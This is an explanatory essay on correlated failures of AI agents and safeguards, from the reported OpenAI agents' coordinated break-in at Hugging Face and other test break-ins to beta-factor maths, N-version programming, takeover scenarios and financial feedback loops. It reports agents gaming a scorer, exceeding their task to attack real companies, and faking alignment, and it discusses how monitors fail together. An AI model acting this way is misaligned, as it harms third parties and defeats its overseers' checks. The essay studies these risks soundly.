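Any of these failures can stay small, but they become dangerous to an insurer through what Hammond and colleagues call destabilising dynamics, in which one agent's behaviour changes another's, which changes a third's, and so on. In a bank run, for example, each withdrawal gives the next depositor a reason to withdraw. A mild version occurred in early 2023, when users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into playing an evil character and posted the results on social media. The chatbot then picked up those posts in later conversations, which made the character easier to bring out.

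Agents can also lead each other to skip checks. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. They then agreed with each other instead of verifying, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing.

Losses of this kind arrive in sequence, each raising the chance of the next, as self-exciting models describe. This can happen even if the agents do not run on the same model, but if they do, a message that misleads one is more likely to mislead the rest. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

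### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could exploit software flaws, and intended each to work alone. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days.

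The trouble began with an unintended defect in the test. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it as a message board. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

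The agents began to divide up the work. One of them issued about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents spent most of their effort trying to fool the program that scored the test. On 11 July, one agent found a weakness at Hugging Face and another confirmed it. Hundreds of agents then left other projects to join the attack. METR concludes that their main aim was to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

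The agents had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would check whether they had reached the answer in the approved way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check. The agents had found a way to produce valid answers within hours of setting up the board and could have cheated successfully then. Because they believed the check existed, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it and attacked another company in the attempt.

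### Copies acting alike

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. METR looked at 533 agents that were on the message board at least four hours before the attack and were still active during it. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, even though the agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

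That figure probably exaggerates how uniformly copies behave, because the 533 agents had already spent hours in a group that was mostly trying to cheat. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the group. If there were at least 20,000 agents and the tasks were evenly distributed, at least 6,000 agents had impossible tasks, which is five times as many as used the board.

Most of the agents were the same model, but they also read the same messages and took assignments from each other, so it is hard to tell whether similarity or contagion led nearly all of them to join the attack. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and warns that these AI readers may have exaggerated how well coordinated the attack was.

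Copies of a model can evidently repeat a harmful mistake without any contact between them. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests, and in every run a single copy was working alone. In one incident, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company.

Copies of the same model can also behave differently in the same situation. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the systems as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. The original run was therefore weak evidence of what the next copy would do.

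Copies of a model can cause losses at the same time even if they don't all behave the same way. In Anthropic's simulation of its most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. If a thousand companies each had an agent in such a situation on the same day, and each agent had a 30% chance of doing harm, about 300 would do so, even if each agent chose independently. The shared situation makes the losses correlated. The simulated rates may not carry over to real use, and Anthropic is cautious about them.

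### One testing company, several laboratories

Meta and Google disclosed similar break-ins by their own models in August and September 2026. Their tests, like Anthropic's, came from Irregular, a company that many AI developers hire to assess their models' security. The model's task was to attack a fictional company inside a simulated network, but Irregular had unintentionally left internet access available. In one scenario, the fictional company also happened to share its name with a real one.

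| Developer | Who built or ran the test | When | Agents involved | How they reached outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | July 2026 | About 700, working together | Exploited an unknown security flaw |
| Anthropic | Irregular | From January 2026 | Seven separate runs of four models | Internet access left on by mistake |
| Google | Irregular | May 2026 | Gemini, in three break-ins | Internet access left on by mistake |
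| Meta | Irregular | Disclosed August 2026 | Muse Spark, in one break-in | Internet access left on by mistake |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents its customers disclosed to one fault, which Irregular has since fixed. A spokesperson later said that Google's case had the same cause, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). News reports disagree about whether OpenAI's case is connected. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) links Irregular to the Hugging Face break-in. But METR describes that attack as growing out of experiments that OpenAI launched itself, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) separates OpenAI's case from the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic.

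Irregular was a single point of failure for Anthropic, Google and Meta. The three companies had different models and security teams, but they had all bought a safety test from Irregular, so they were all exposed to its mistake. The differences between their models gave no protection because the fault was in the test environment. For an insurer, their incidents are close to a single observation of a shared fault.

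The fault rarely led to a break-in. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. It also says the real company's website lacked common security measures, so most leading models could easily have attacked it.

The models differed more in what they did once they were on the internet. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases when it identified the companies as real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. A single action by Claude Mythos 5 reached many systems through a common tool. It published a malicious software package in a public library, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

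Such incidents can also start without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

The announcements make the incidents look closer together than they were. OpenAI disclosed its break-in on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July, and Irregular informed Google at about the same time. But the earliest known Anthropic incident dates from January and Google's from May. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident. An analyst who used the announcement dates would see a cluster in the summer, not a shared fault that had gone unnoticed for about six months.

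### Losses so far

All these incidents happened in tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. It found that the security filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. METR thinks OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the Hugging Face attack.

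But agents outside tests also have many ways to message each other. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that email, Slack and shared documents could connect people's personal agents much as the message board connected OpenAI's agents. He thinks this would supply everything needed for a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one system to the next.

As of July 2026, Trout and colleagues had found no major loss from a weakness shared across AI models, and no catastrophic loss from interacting agents. They do not say the same of single points of failure, for which the CrowdStrike outage is an expensive precedent. The later accounts of the test incidents give no reason to revise their findings. Google says its model did no damage, and METR, Anthropic and Irregular do not report a large financial loss or an insurance claim. But none of them was trying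 to measure losses, and insurers tend to keep their claims data private.

Trout and colleagues were also somewhat reassured that failures among interacting agents had not lasted long. The Hugging Face attack weakens that argument, since it lasted about two days and grew out of several days of unsanctioned cooperation. It faded on 12 July largely because many of the agents' runs ended, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day.

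## Backups and safeguards that fail together

AI companies rarely rely on a single safeguard. A request for help with a weapon might have to get past the model's training to refuse, a filter on requests and a monitor on answers. Engineers call this defence in depth. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it, as Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. The extra layers add less protection if they miss the same cases.

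### Why engineers multiply

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If harm occurs only when several safeguards all fail, the risk in a safety case is often calculated by multiplying their failure probabilities. Suppose three safeguards each miss 5% of dangerous cases. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of dangerous cases, or one in 8,000.

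Multiplying the safeguards' individual miss rates takes much less testing than measuring the whole system's miss rate directly. A few hundred dangerous cases are enough to estimate a 5% miss rate for one safeguard. A company would need about 24,000 cases without a single miss to show directly that the whole system misses no more than one in 8,000. Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, in which ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time fail together once in ten billion cases. Confirming that would take about 30 billion cases.

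Nobody can run such a test, so the tiny number comes almost entirely from assuming independence. If the ten safeguards always failed together, the true figure would be 10%. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption for software that has to be extremely reliable. They also thought the other arguments for independence were too weak to treat it as an axiom.

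### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have a standard correction, which Karl Fleming proposed in 1975 for redundant safety systems. Let p be the chance that a safeguard misses a dangerous case. The beta factor, β, is the share of those misses that come from a cause which also disables the other safeguards. The shared cause therefore occurs with probability c = βp. When it does not occur, each safeguard still has some chance q of missing the case by itself. Together these must add up to p:

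p = c + (1 − c)·q, so q = (p − c) / (1 − c)

All k safeguards miss a case if the shared cause occurs, or if it does not and each of them misses separately:

Chance that all k miss = c + (1 − c)·q^k

If each safeguard misses 5% of the time (p) and a fifth of those misses come from a cause that defeats all three safeguards at once (β = 0.2), that shared cause occurs 1% of the time (c). When it is absent, each safeguard still misses about 4.04% of the time (q). The chance that all three miss is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404³, or about 1%, which is about 80 times the chance if the safeguards failed independently.

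| Beta factor | All three safeguards miss | Multiple of the independent figure | All ten miss, if there are ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0125% | 1 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 0.005 | 0.037% | 3 | 0.025% |
| 0.05 | 0.26% | 21 | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 81 | 1.0% |
| 0.46 | 2.3% | 184 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 400 | 5% |

Nearly all of the 1% comes from the first term, c, which does not depend on the number of safeguards, so going from three safeguards to ten would barely reduce the total. Halving every safeguard's miss rate would halve the total, and removing the shared cause would cut it to less than 0.01%.

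The beta factor is close to the correlation used earlier for AI models' errors. In this model, the correlation between two safeguards' misses is β(1 − q), or about 0.19 in the example. Correlations were higher in most tests of AI models, so a beta factor of 0.2 is not pessimistic for safeguards built on language models.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers had this argument forty years ago over N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides between the outputs. Some supporters thought voting would make up for weak versions, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

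Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 such programs, each of which decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million random inputs.

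Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if their failures had been independent, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Students at both universities had made the same mistakes. Four of them, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged. They also cautioned that they had tested only one problem, and that N-version programming might still be useful.

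Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages to write 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

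Voting still reduced failures, but only about threefold. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one, a reduction of roughly a thousandfold. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed, but a buyer would not know in advance which ones.

### A claim to tolerate almost any correlation

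In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) propose voting to make AI agents reliable enough for business. Their target is the manufacturing standard of 3.4 errors per million actions. They calculate that thirteen agents, each with a 5% error rate, can meet it by majority vote if their errors are independent. They then say that eleven such agents could tolerate an error correlation of about 0.99.

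Their own formula contradicts this. It treats the agents as perfectly correlated in a fraction r of cases and independent in the rest:

Error rate of the vote = (1 − r) × (error rate if independent) + r × p

At a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.5, the second term alone is 2.5%, or 25,000 errors per million, which is over 7,000 times the target.

Patel and colleagues make a mistake in solving for r, the largest tolerable correlation. It should be (T − I)/(p − I), where T is the target error rate, I is the error rate of an independent vote, and p is the error rate of a single agent. They put p − T on top instead, which gives one minus the right answer. Their 0.99 is therefore roughly the share of cases in which the agents must be independent. For thirteen agents, I is about 1.0 per million, so the largest tolerable correlation is about 0.00005. Eleven agents miss the target at any correlation,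 because they would make 5.8 errors per million even if they were independent.

The paper reports a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, low compared with most of the measurements described earlier. Even that correlation implies an error rate of 0.4%, or about 4,000 per million. The paper nonetheless reports 3.4 errors per million in three business uses. According to its appendix, the reported rates were calculated with the formula for independent votes, so they are not counts of observed errors.

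### When the vote itself fails

A vote also adds a component that can break. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, November 2026) examined this in a system that reads official web pages about chemicals and lists each substance's hazard warnings. Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times, making 270 calls, of which three failed for technical reasons. GPT-5-mini made no errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model small enough for a company to run itself, made 30. The majority vote corrected 36 of these 37 errors and made one error itself, so a company that used only GPT-5-mini would have done at least as well.

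The vote's single error came from the rule for combining answers. A server fault had removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree on every warning, and one of them had left a warning out. To allow for faults in the voter, Tunctürk and colleagues use a formula like the one for the beta factor:

System failure = v + (1 − v) × (chance that at least two models fail)

If the voter fails with probability v, adding more models cannot bring the whole system's failure rate below v. If v were 5%, the system would fail an estimated 8% to 11% of the time, hardly better than Gemini alone at 8% to 13%.

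The study is too small to show whether the models' errors are correlated. Most of the 270 calls repeat the same few pages. All of Gemini's errors came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. If their errors had been independent, both models would have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. That could be chance, because if one model has trouble with one of seven substances and another with three, there is a 4 in 7 chance that they don't overlap.

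Tunctürk and colleagues also tried different beta factors, which made little difference. This is partly because they apply the beta factor only to the failures of the best model, which hardly ever fails. The calculation has no term for the case where the two weaker models share a blind spot and outvote the best one.

### AI reviewers from different vendors

A company that uses one AI model to check another can reduce shared blind spots by buying the checker from a different vendor. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander estimated in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that about 46% of the checker's misses would still share a cause with the model it checks (a beta factor of 0.46). IEC 61508, an international safety standard, expects 0.5% to 5% for electronics with deliberately different designs.

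Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the 46% rather than measuring it. They start from Kohli's panel of nine AI judges, which they count as two independent votes. By the formula for the effective number, that implies a correlation of 0.44. They then assume that each reviewer misses 10% of faults and use the beta-factor model to convert the correlation into the 46%.

The assumed miss rate hardly matters, since 5% would give a beta factor of 0.45 and 30% would give 0.53. Nor does the rounding matter much, since Kohli's more exact figure of 2.2 votes gives 0.41. Three other assumptions are more important:

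- **The task carries over.** Kohli's judges decided how pairs of sentences relate, whereas an auditor looks for faults in an agent's work. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the comparison indicative.
- **All of the correlation comes from shared components.** Reviewers with nothing in common will still tend to miss the same hard faults, as Knight and Leveson's students did.
- **A shared cause defeats every reviewer.** Faults could instead range smoothly from easy to hard, so that each extra reviewer has some chance of catching even the hardest.

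The last assumption determines whether adding reviewers is worthwhile. The beta-factor model and a model in which faults range smoothly in difficulty can match the same miss rate and the same correlation between pairs of reviewers. Under the beta-factor model, 4.65% of faults get past all of three reviewers and 4.64% get past all of nine. If difficulty varies smoothly, the figures are 3.2% for three reviewers and 0.94% for nine. Data on pairs fit both models equally well, so 46% is the most that the correlation allows and could be far too high.

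Ghanem and Al-Bander say that the beta factor for AI auditors has not been measured. The comparison with electronics is therefore rough, but it suggests that changing vendors adds only weak diversity. For the most important checks, they recommend adding ordinary code that follows fixed rules, such as a program that matches invoices to orders. Such code shares no training data with the model, though its author may have misunderstood the task in the same way.

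### Automation that fails everywhere

The safeguards so far protect one product or company. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a similar problem for a society that has handed much of its work to AI. Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks people may eventually be unable to recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many AI systems stop doing their jobs at about the same time. The argument has four premises:

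1. People come to rely on AI in so many places, including government and the military, that they could not cope if much of it failed at once.
2. Some of the systems seek influence. Training may not remove this tendency, because a system that wants influence has good reason to behave well during training.
3. Automated safeguards are needed to catch such systems, and the same training can give the safeguards the same tendency.
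4. Something causes many systems to fail together.

Christiano describes two ways the fourth could happen. The first is through a shared incentive. Influence-seeking systems do best by being useful while people are firmly in charge, but once a collapse would leave them with more influence than cooperating would, they all have a reason to stop cooperating. The second is through a shared shock, such as a war or a cyberattack. A few systems behave badly in unfamiliar conditions, which makes conditions stranger for the others, and the failures spread. A shared shock does not require any system to want influence, so this route remains possible even if the second premise is wrong.

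In either case the beta factor would be low in ordinary years and high in a crisis. A long record of small, unrelated failures would then be of little use for estimating the risk of a large, correlated one. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones as a warning.

In a reply to the essay, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police each other. Ngo compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup on the same day. The world might not recover from that, but it is unlikely because leaders have no good way to coordinate it. Wei Dai replied that strong coordination may not be necessary, since many Chinese generals became warlords at around the same time in the early twentieth century. The break-in at Hugging Face, in which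 hundreds of agents organised themselves through an improvised message board, gives Wei Dai's view some support, although those agents, unlike the influential systems Ngo described, had no position in society to lose.

Ngo later became more sceptical because the essay does not specify which failures would be impossible to recover from, or whether AI would have to control armies or infrastructure first. This is probably the weakest part of the argument. Correlated failures are easy to imagine, and smaller ones have already happened, but whether people could recover depends on those missing details. Carl Shulman raised a different doubt, that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to fix the rest before an unrecoverable failure happened. Christiano also thinks the most likely outcome is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

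### Whether alignment techniques share weaknesses

Christiano's third premise depends partly on whether something that defeats one safety technique would also defeat the rest. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend, examining which of seven general conditions, or "failure modes", could make each technique fail.

| Technique | How it should work | Failure modes that apply, out of seven |
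|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model rates the answers, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which learns to outperform it | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue, and a human judge picks the more convincing | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change patterns inside the model linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
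| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easy ones for AI helpers, and a model learns from the combined result | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. They also have five failure modes in common. All three could fail if:

- AI capabilities jump suddenly or go far beyond human ability
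- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour
- training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely
- checking an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations

The last of these applies to every technique except Scientist AI. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few failure modes, but they share one, which is that companies may not be willing to use them if they make AI less capable or much more expensive. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, two techniques whose weaknesses barely overlap, although nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice.

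These counts are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It is inconsistent in places. For example, their summary table lists iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and testing, which companies would normally use as further layers.

Two techniques can share a failure mode and still rarely fail together, because Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. But a shared failure mode can make joint failure much more likely even if that chance is well below 100%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that models learn to fake good behaviour early in training. If they do, each of three techniques has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. If they don't, none of the techniques fails.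 Each technique then has a 5% chance of failing overall, like the three safeguards. The chance that all three fail is 10% × 0.5³, or 1.25%, which is 100 times what it would be if the failures were fully independent.

Adding techniques helps much more here than in the beta-factor model. With ten techniques, the chance that all fail drops to about 0.01%, because the shared condition weakens each one without defeating it outright. The main question is whether real conditions weaken techniques or defeat them, and we cannot determine that from Dung and Mai's table.

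The chance that an alignment technique will fail will be hard to measure. If a filter misses 5% of cases, its owner can count the misses. A 5% chance that an alignment technique fails may instead mean a 5% chance that it does not work at all on the next generation of models. Developers will see only one outcome for each generation, and testing more cases won't help much if the models behave differently under test.

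### Why layers are still worth having

If harm requires every safeguard to fail, adding another cannot make a miss more likely, provided it does not interfere with the others. In the three-safeguard example, dependence raises the overall miss rate from 0.0125% to 1%, which is still below the 5% that the best single safeguard would miss. Under majority voting, adding safeguards can raise the miss rate, because two bad ones can outvote a good one.

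Extra layers do have drawbacks. If three safeguards each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, together they could block nearly 6%. If a second check misses exactly the same errors as the first and also rejects some good work, errors become a larger share of what gets through. Extra layers can also tempt people to accept weaker components because the multiplied figure looks so small, as the mail-order suggestion illustrates.

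A company can measure much of the dependence between its filters and monitors by running them all on the same dangerous cases. Out of 1,000 cases, a safeguard with a 5% miss rate would miss about 50. A second, independent safeguard with the same miss rate would miss two or three of those 50, while one with a beta factor of 0.2 would miss about 12. Adding a third safeguard to the test would help show whether the remaining cases get past every safeguard or are merely hard to catch. The main limitation is that the test can include only kinds of danger somebody has thought of.

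Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different ways from the rest over a more reliable one that fails when they do. In the example with a beta factor of 0.2, about 1.16% of cases get past both of the first two safeguards. Adding a third of the same kind reduces this only to 1%, whereas a much worse safeguard that misses 20% of cases but shares no weakness with the other two would reduce it to 0.23%.

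## Risks that respond to how people measure and manage them

A filter that misses 5% of dangerous requests this month may miss 20% next month, even if nobody changes it, because attackers have learned which wordings get past it. The risk is endogenous, meaning the system itself generates or amplifies it. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) expect such risk wherever people's reactions to their surroundings change those surroundings.

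London's Millennium Bridge met both conditions when it opened on 10 June 2000. Thousands of people walked onto it, and within moments it swayed so violently that some clung to the side rails. The bridge could easily carry their weight, and the swaying would have seemed very unlikely in advance. Each walker pushes slightly left with one foot and slightly right with the other, about a tenth as hard as they push down. If a thousand people walk independently, these sideways pushes nearly cancel out, and the chance that everyone is in step is close to zero.

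But once a gust of wind moved the bridge, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which pushed the bridge further and made everyone adjust again. Danielsson and Shin conclude that a large crowd was almost certain to end up in step. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) later argued that the swaying can start before anyone falls into step, because each person's efforts to stay upright feed energy into the bridge. In both explanations, the walkers' reactions cause the problem. In tests after the closure, the movement grew only slightly as the crowd grew to 156 people, then rose sharply with ten more, so a trial with 100 people would have given little warning.

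### Selling that forces more selling

Borrowing can create a similar loop in financial markets. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of shares with $10 million of its own money (its equity) and $90 million of borrowed money. Its leverage, or assets divided by equity, is 10, the most its lender allows. If share prices fall by 2%, the fund has $98 million of shares and still owes $90 million, so its equity falls to $8 million and its leverage rises to 12.25. With $8 million of equity, it may hold only $80 million of shares, so it has to sell $18 million of them and use the proceeds to repay debt.

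If the fund is small, its sale hardly moves the price, and the selling stops there. If it is large, or if many funds hold the same shares, the sale lowers the price and causes a further loss. Each $1 million lost forces the fund to sell another $9 million of shares. If the fund has $A million in assets and each $1 million of shares sold lowers the price by a fraction k, each sale is 9kA times as large as the one before it.

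| Price fall for each $10 million sold | Total the fund sells | Total price fall | Equity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $18 million | 2% | $8.0 million |
| 0.5% | $28 million | 3.3% | $6.9 million |
| 1% | $46 million | 6.4% | $4.9 million |
| 2% | $81 million | 17% | $1.0 million |

The original shock is 2% in every row. In the last row, the second sale ($26 million) is larger than the first, and the fund loses about 90% of its equity. The data for a risk model fitted to days when nobody had to sell would include many falls of 2% but no information about the fall of 17%.

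In October 1987 many investors used portfolio insurance, a trading rule that limits losses by selling shares as their price falls. According to Danielsson and Shin, formal programmes covered about $100 billion, or 3% of the market. Between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October the market fell by about 10%. The rules required $12 billion of sales, but investors had sold only about $4 billion by the weekend. On Monday stock markets fell by about 23%.

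Danielsson simulated such a rule over nine weeks, once with trades that moved the price and once with trades that did not, using the same random shocks. The price started at $100, and for six weeks the two versions stayed within $6 of each other. In the seventh week the price was $82 without the feedback and $53 with it. Someone who watched only the first six weeks would have had almost no evidence of the feedback.

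### AI in a financial crisis

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, consider what would happen if AI systems made such decisions for banks and funds. They reduce a firm's choice after a shock to "staying", which means keeping its assets or buying more, or "running", which means selling, calling in loans and hoarding cash. The firm should run if a crisis is coming and stay otherwise.

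Suppose holding its assets through a crisis would cost a bank $100 million, and selling them when there is no crisis would cost it $5 million. The bank does better to sell if it thinks the chance of a crisis is above 5/105, or about 5%. But each bank's sales make a crisis more likely for the others, so a shock that leads one bank to sell can lead the rest to sell too.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to steady markets after small shocks, because a system that predicts a price fall will be temporary will quickly buy, but to make large shocks worse. In a large shock, the first seller gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so firms have reason to sell quickly. With AI, a crisis that used to take days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. In 1907 the banker J. P. Morgan persuaded other Wall Street banks to help contain a panic, but an AI system might sell everything before anyone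 could reach its owner. If many firms also buy their data and analysis from the same few suppliers, their systems are more likely to reach the same conclusion at the same time.

As a result, ordinary days would be calmer and bad days more extreme. This would make it harder to estimate risk from past losses, because the record would look more reassuring as the worst case got worse.

This argument rests on economic theory and on older trading algorithms, such as those used in 1987. Danielsson and Uthemann knew of no notable crisis that AI had caused. They cite experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to collude without being told to, and in which GPT-4 traded on an illegal tip and lied about it. None of these experiments involved a run. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised similar concerns in *Financial Stability in Focus* in April 2025. The committee added that trading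 models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

Authorities can sometimes weaken the loop by changing the rules that force people to sell. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British regulators suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks should promise to step in automatically once prices fall by a set amount. AI systems that factored in the promise would have no reason to bet on a deeper fall. But if the promise is badly designed, firms may take more risk because they expect a rescue.

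### Tail estimates without tail data

A bank can measure yesterday's share price, but it needs a model to infer the chance of a crash from past prices. Danielsson's *When risk models hallucinate* compares such models to chatbots that answer every question, even those they have no information about. A risk model trained on ordinary days will still produce a figure for the chance of a crash, and that figure will look as precise as any other.

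Danielsson and Uthemann report that a typical OECD country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. Four years of daily prices, about 1,000 observations, therefore have a 91% chance of containing no crisis year. When the data contain no crisis, the estimate for one has to come from the shape of the curve that the modeller chose.

The choice of distribution can greatly change the estimated risk of extreme losses. If a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, the normal distribution implies that it falls by more than 2% on about 2.3% of days. A common heavy-tailed alternative (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation) implies about 2.0%. But a fall of more than 5% is expected about once in 14,000 years under the normal distribution and once in two and a half years under the heavy-tailed one. Real share prices provide enough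 data to reject the normal distribution, but there are even fewer data on larger falls, so it is again hard to tell which distribution is right for them.

*Model risk of risk models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2017) found that different risk models give similar readings in calm periods and disagree much more when markets are in distress. Agreement between models in calm periods is therefore weak evidence that any of them will be right during market distress.

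Endogenous risk makes this worse than an ordinary shortage of data. Firms do not announce how they will behave in a crisis, and probably do not know, so their reactions are missing from every dataset. Quiet markets can also encourage the borrowing that makes the next crisis worse. Danielsson (2022) argues in *Perceived and actual risk* that the risk estimated by models is negatively correlated with actual risk. For AI, the equivalent would be companies removing human checks because a year passed with few incidents.

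### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general mathematical description of such feedbacks. A prediction is "performative" if people's reactions to it change the outcome. Write θ for the prediction, or for the settings of the model that makes it, and z for the outcome. D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes once people have reacted to θ, and ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for using θ when the outcome is z. The performative risk is

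PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

A standard model would hold D fixed. Here θ affects both the penalty and the outcomes, so a prediction can be good in two senses. A stable prediction is the best one for the outcomes that follow from it, so a forecaster who retrains on the new data has no reason to change it. An optimal prediction has the lowest performative risk, counting its effect on the outcomes.

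Suppose a regulator publishes the chance that a company using AI agents will have a serious incident this year. If it published 0%, companies would take no precautions and the true chance would be 30%. Each percentage point added to the published figure would lead companies to take precautions that lower the true chance by half a point. Publishing 20% would therefore lower the true chance by 10 points, from 30% to 20%, which makes 20% the stable prediction.

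The optimal prediction is higher than the accurate one of 20%. If the penalty is the squared error, with an incident counted as 1 and no incident as 0, publishing 27.5% gives the lowest average penalty. The true chance then falls to 16.25%, so the published figure is wrong. But the average penalty is 0.149, compared with 0.160 for publishing 20%, because incidents have become rarer and so easier to predict. A forecaster who is paid for a good score can therefore have a reason to exaggerate the risk.

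A regulator could also find the stable point by trial and error. If it publishes 30%, it will observe a rate of 15%. If it then publishes 15%, it will observe 22.5%, then 18.75%, and so on towards 20%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining converges if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the distribution of outcomes can move for each unit of change in θ, γ is the minimum curvature of the penalty, and β is the most that the penalty's slope can change for each unit of change in the prediction or the outcome. For the squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. In the example it is 0.5. If companies reacted more strongly, lowering the true chance by 1.2 points for every point published, a regulator that started at 15% would observe 12%, then 15.6%, 11.3% and 16.5%, with the swings growing each year.

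The leveraged fund follows a similar rule, since its selling tapers off once each sale is smaller than the last. But the theorem holds only if people react the same way every time, and attackers who learn from each attempt do not. It also requires that small changes in θ have small effects, which would not be true of a system with a threshold like the bridge's. Even if retraining converges, it may settle at a level of risk that nobody would accept.

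### Attackers who study the defences

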